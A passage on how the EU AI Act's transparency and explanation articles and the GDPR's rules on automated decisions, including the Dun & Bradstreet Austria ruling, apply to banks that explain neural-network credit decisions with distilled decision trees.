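Legislators can't avoid the problem so easily, because a court may have to decide whether a company has complied. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 applies when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on people who consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

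Neither article prescribes a type of model or a minimum fidelity. Orgad and colleagues write that the Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems, but this is less precise than the Act's wording. Zhong more carefully notes that the requirements depend on how people use the system and that the law doesn't require the same kind of explanation for every output.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For uses such as credit scoring, they would then apply from December 2027 at the latest. A bank therefore has to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to it.

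The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, has applied since 25 May 2018. Creel says it contains a "right to explanation", but lawyers have long disputed this. The only reference to an explanation of the decision is in the preamble, which isn't binding. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards such as human intervention. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

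In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice resolved part of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Telling people how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but giving them a complex formula is not.

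If a bank makes its decisions with a distilled tree, it can probably meet this standard easily. The path through the tree, without its unneeded conditions, is a short account of the rule the bank actually applied. If the network makes the decisions, the tree describes principles that the network may not have applied, even when both reach the same decision. The bank could still use the tree to find a likely explanation, then test it by changing the applicant's debt in the network's input and seeing whether the decision changes.

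Article 13 is easier to satisfy with a tree that only explains the network, because the article concerns the organisation that uses the system. A tree could help a bank interpret the output of a network it has bought, as long as the seller states how often the tree is wrong and for which applicants. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs more. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask whether explanations help affected people contest decisions, and a path from a tree that didn't make the decision could lead the applicant to dispute the wrong facts.
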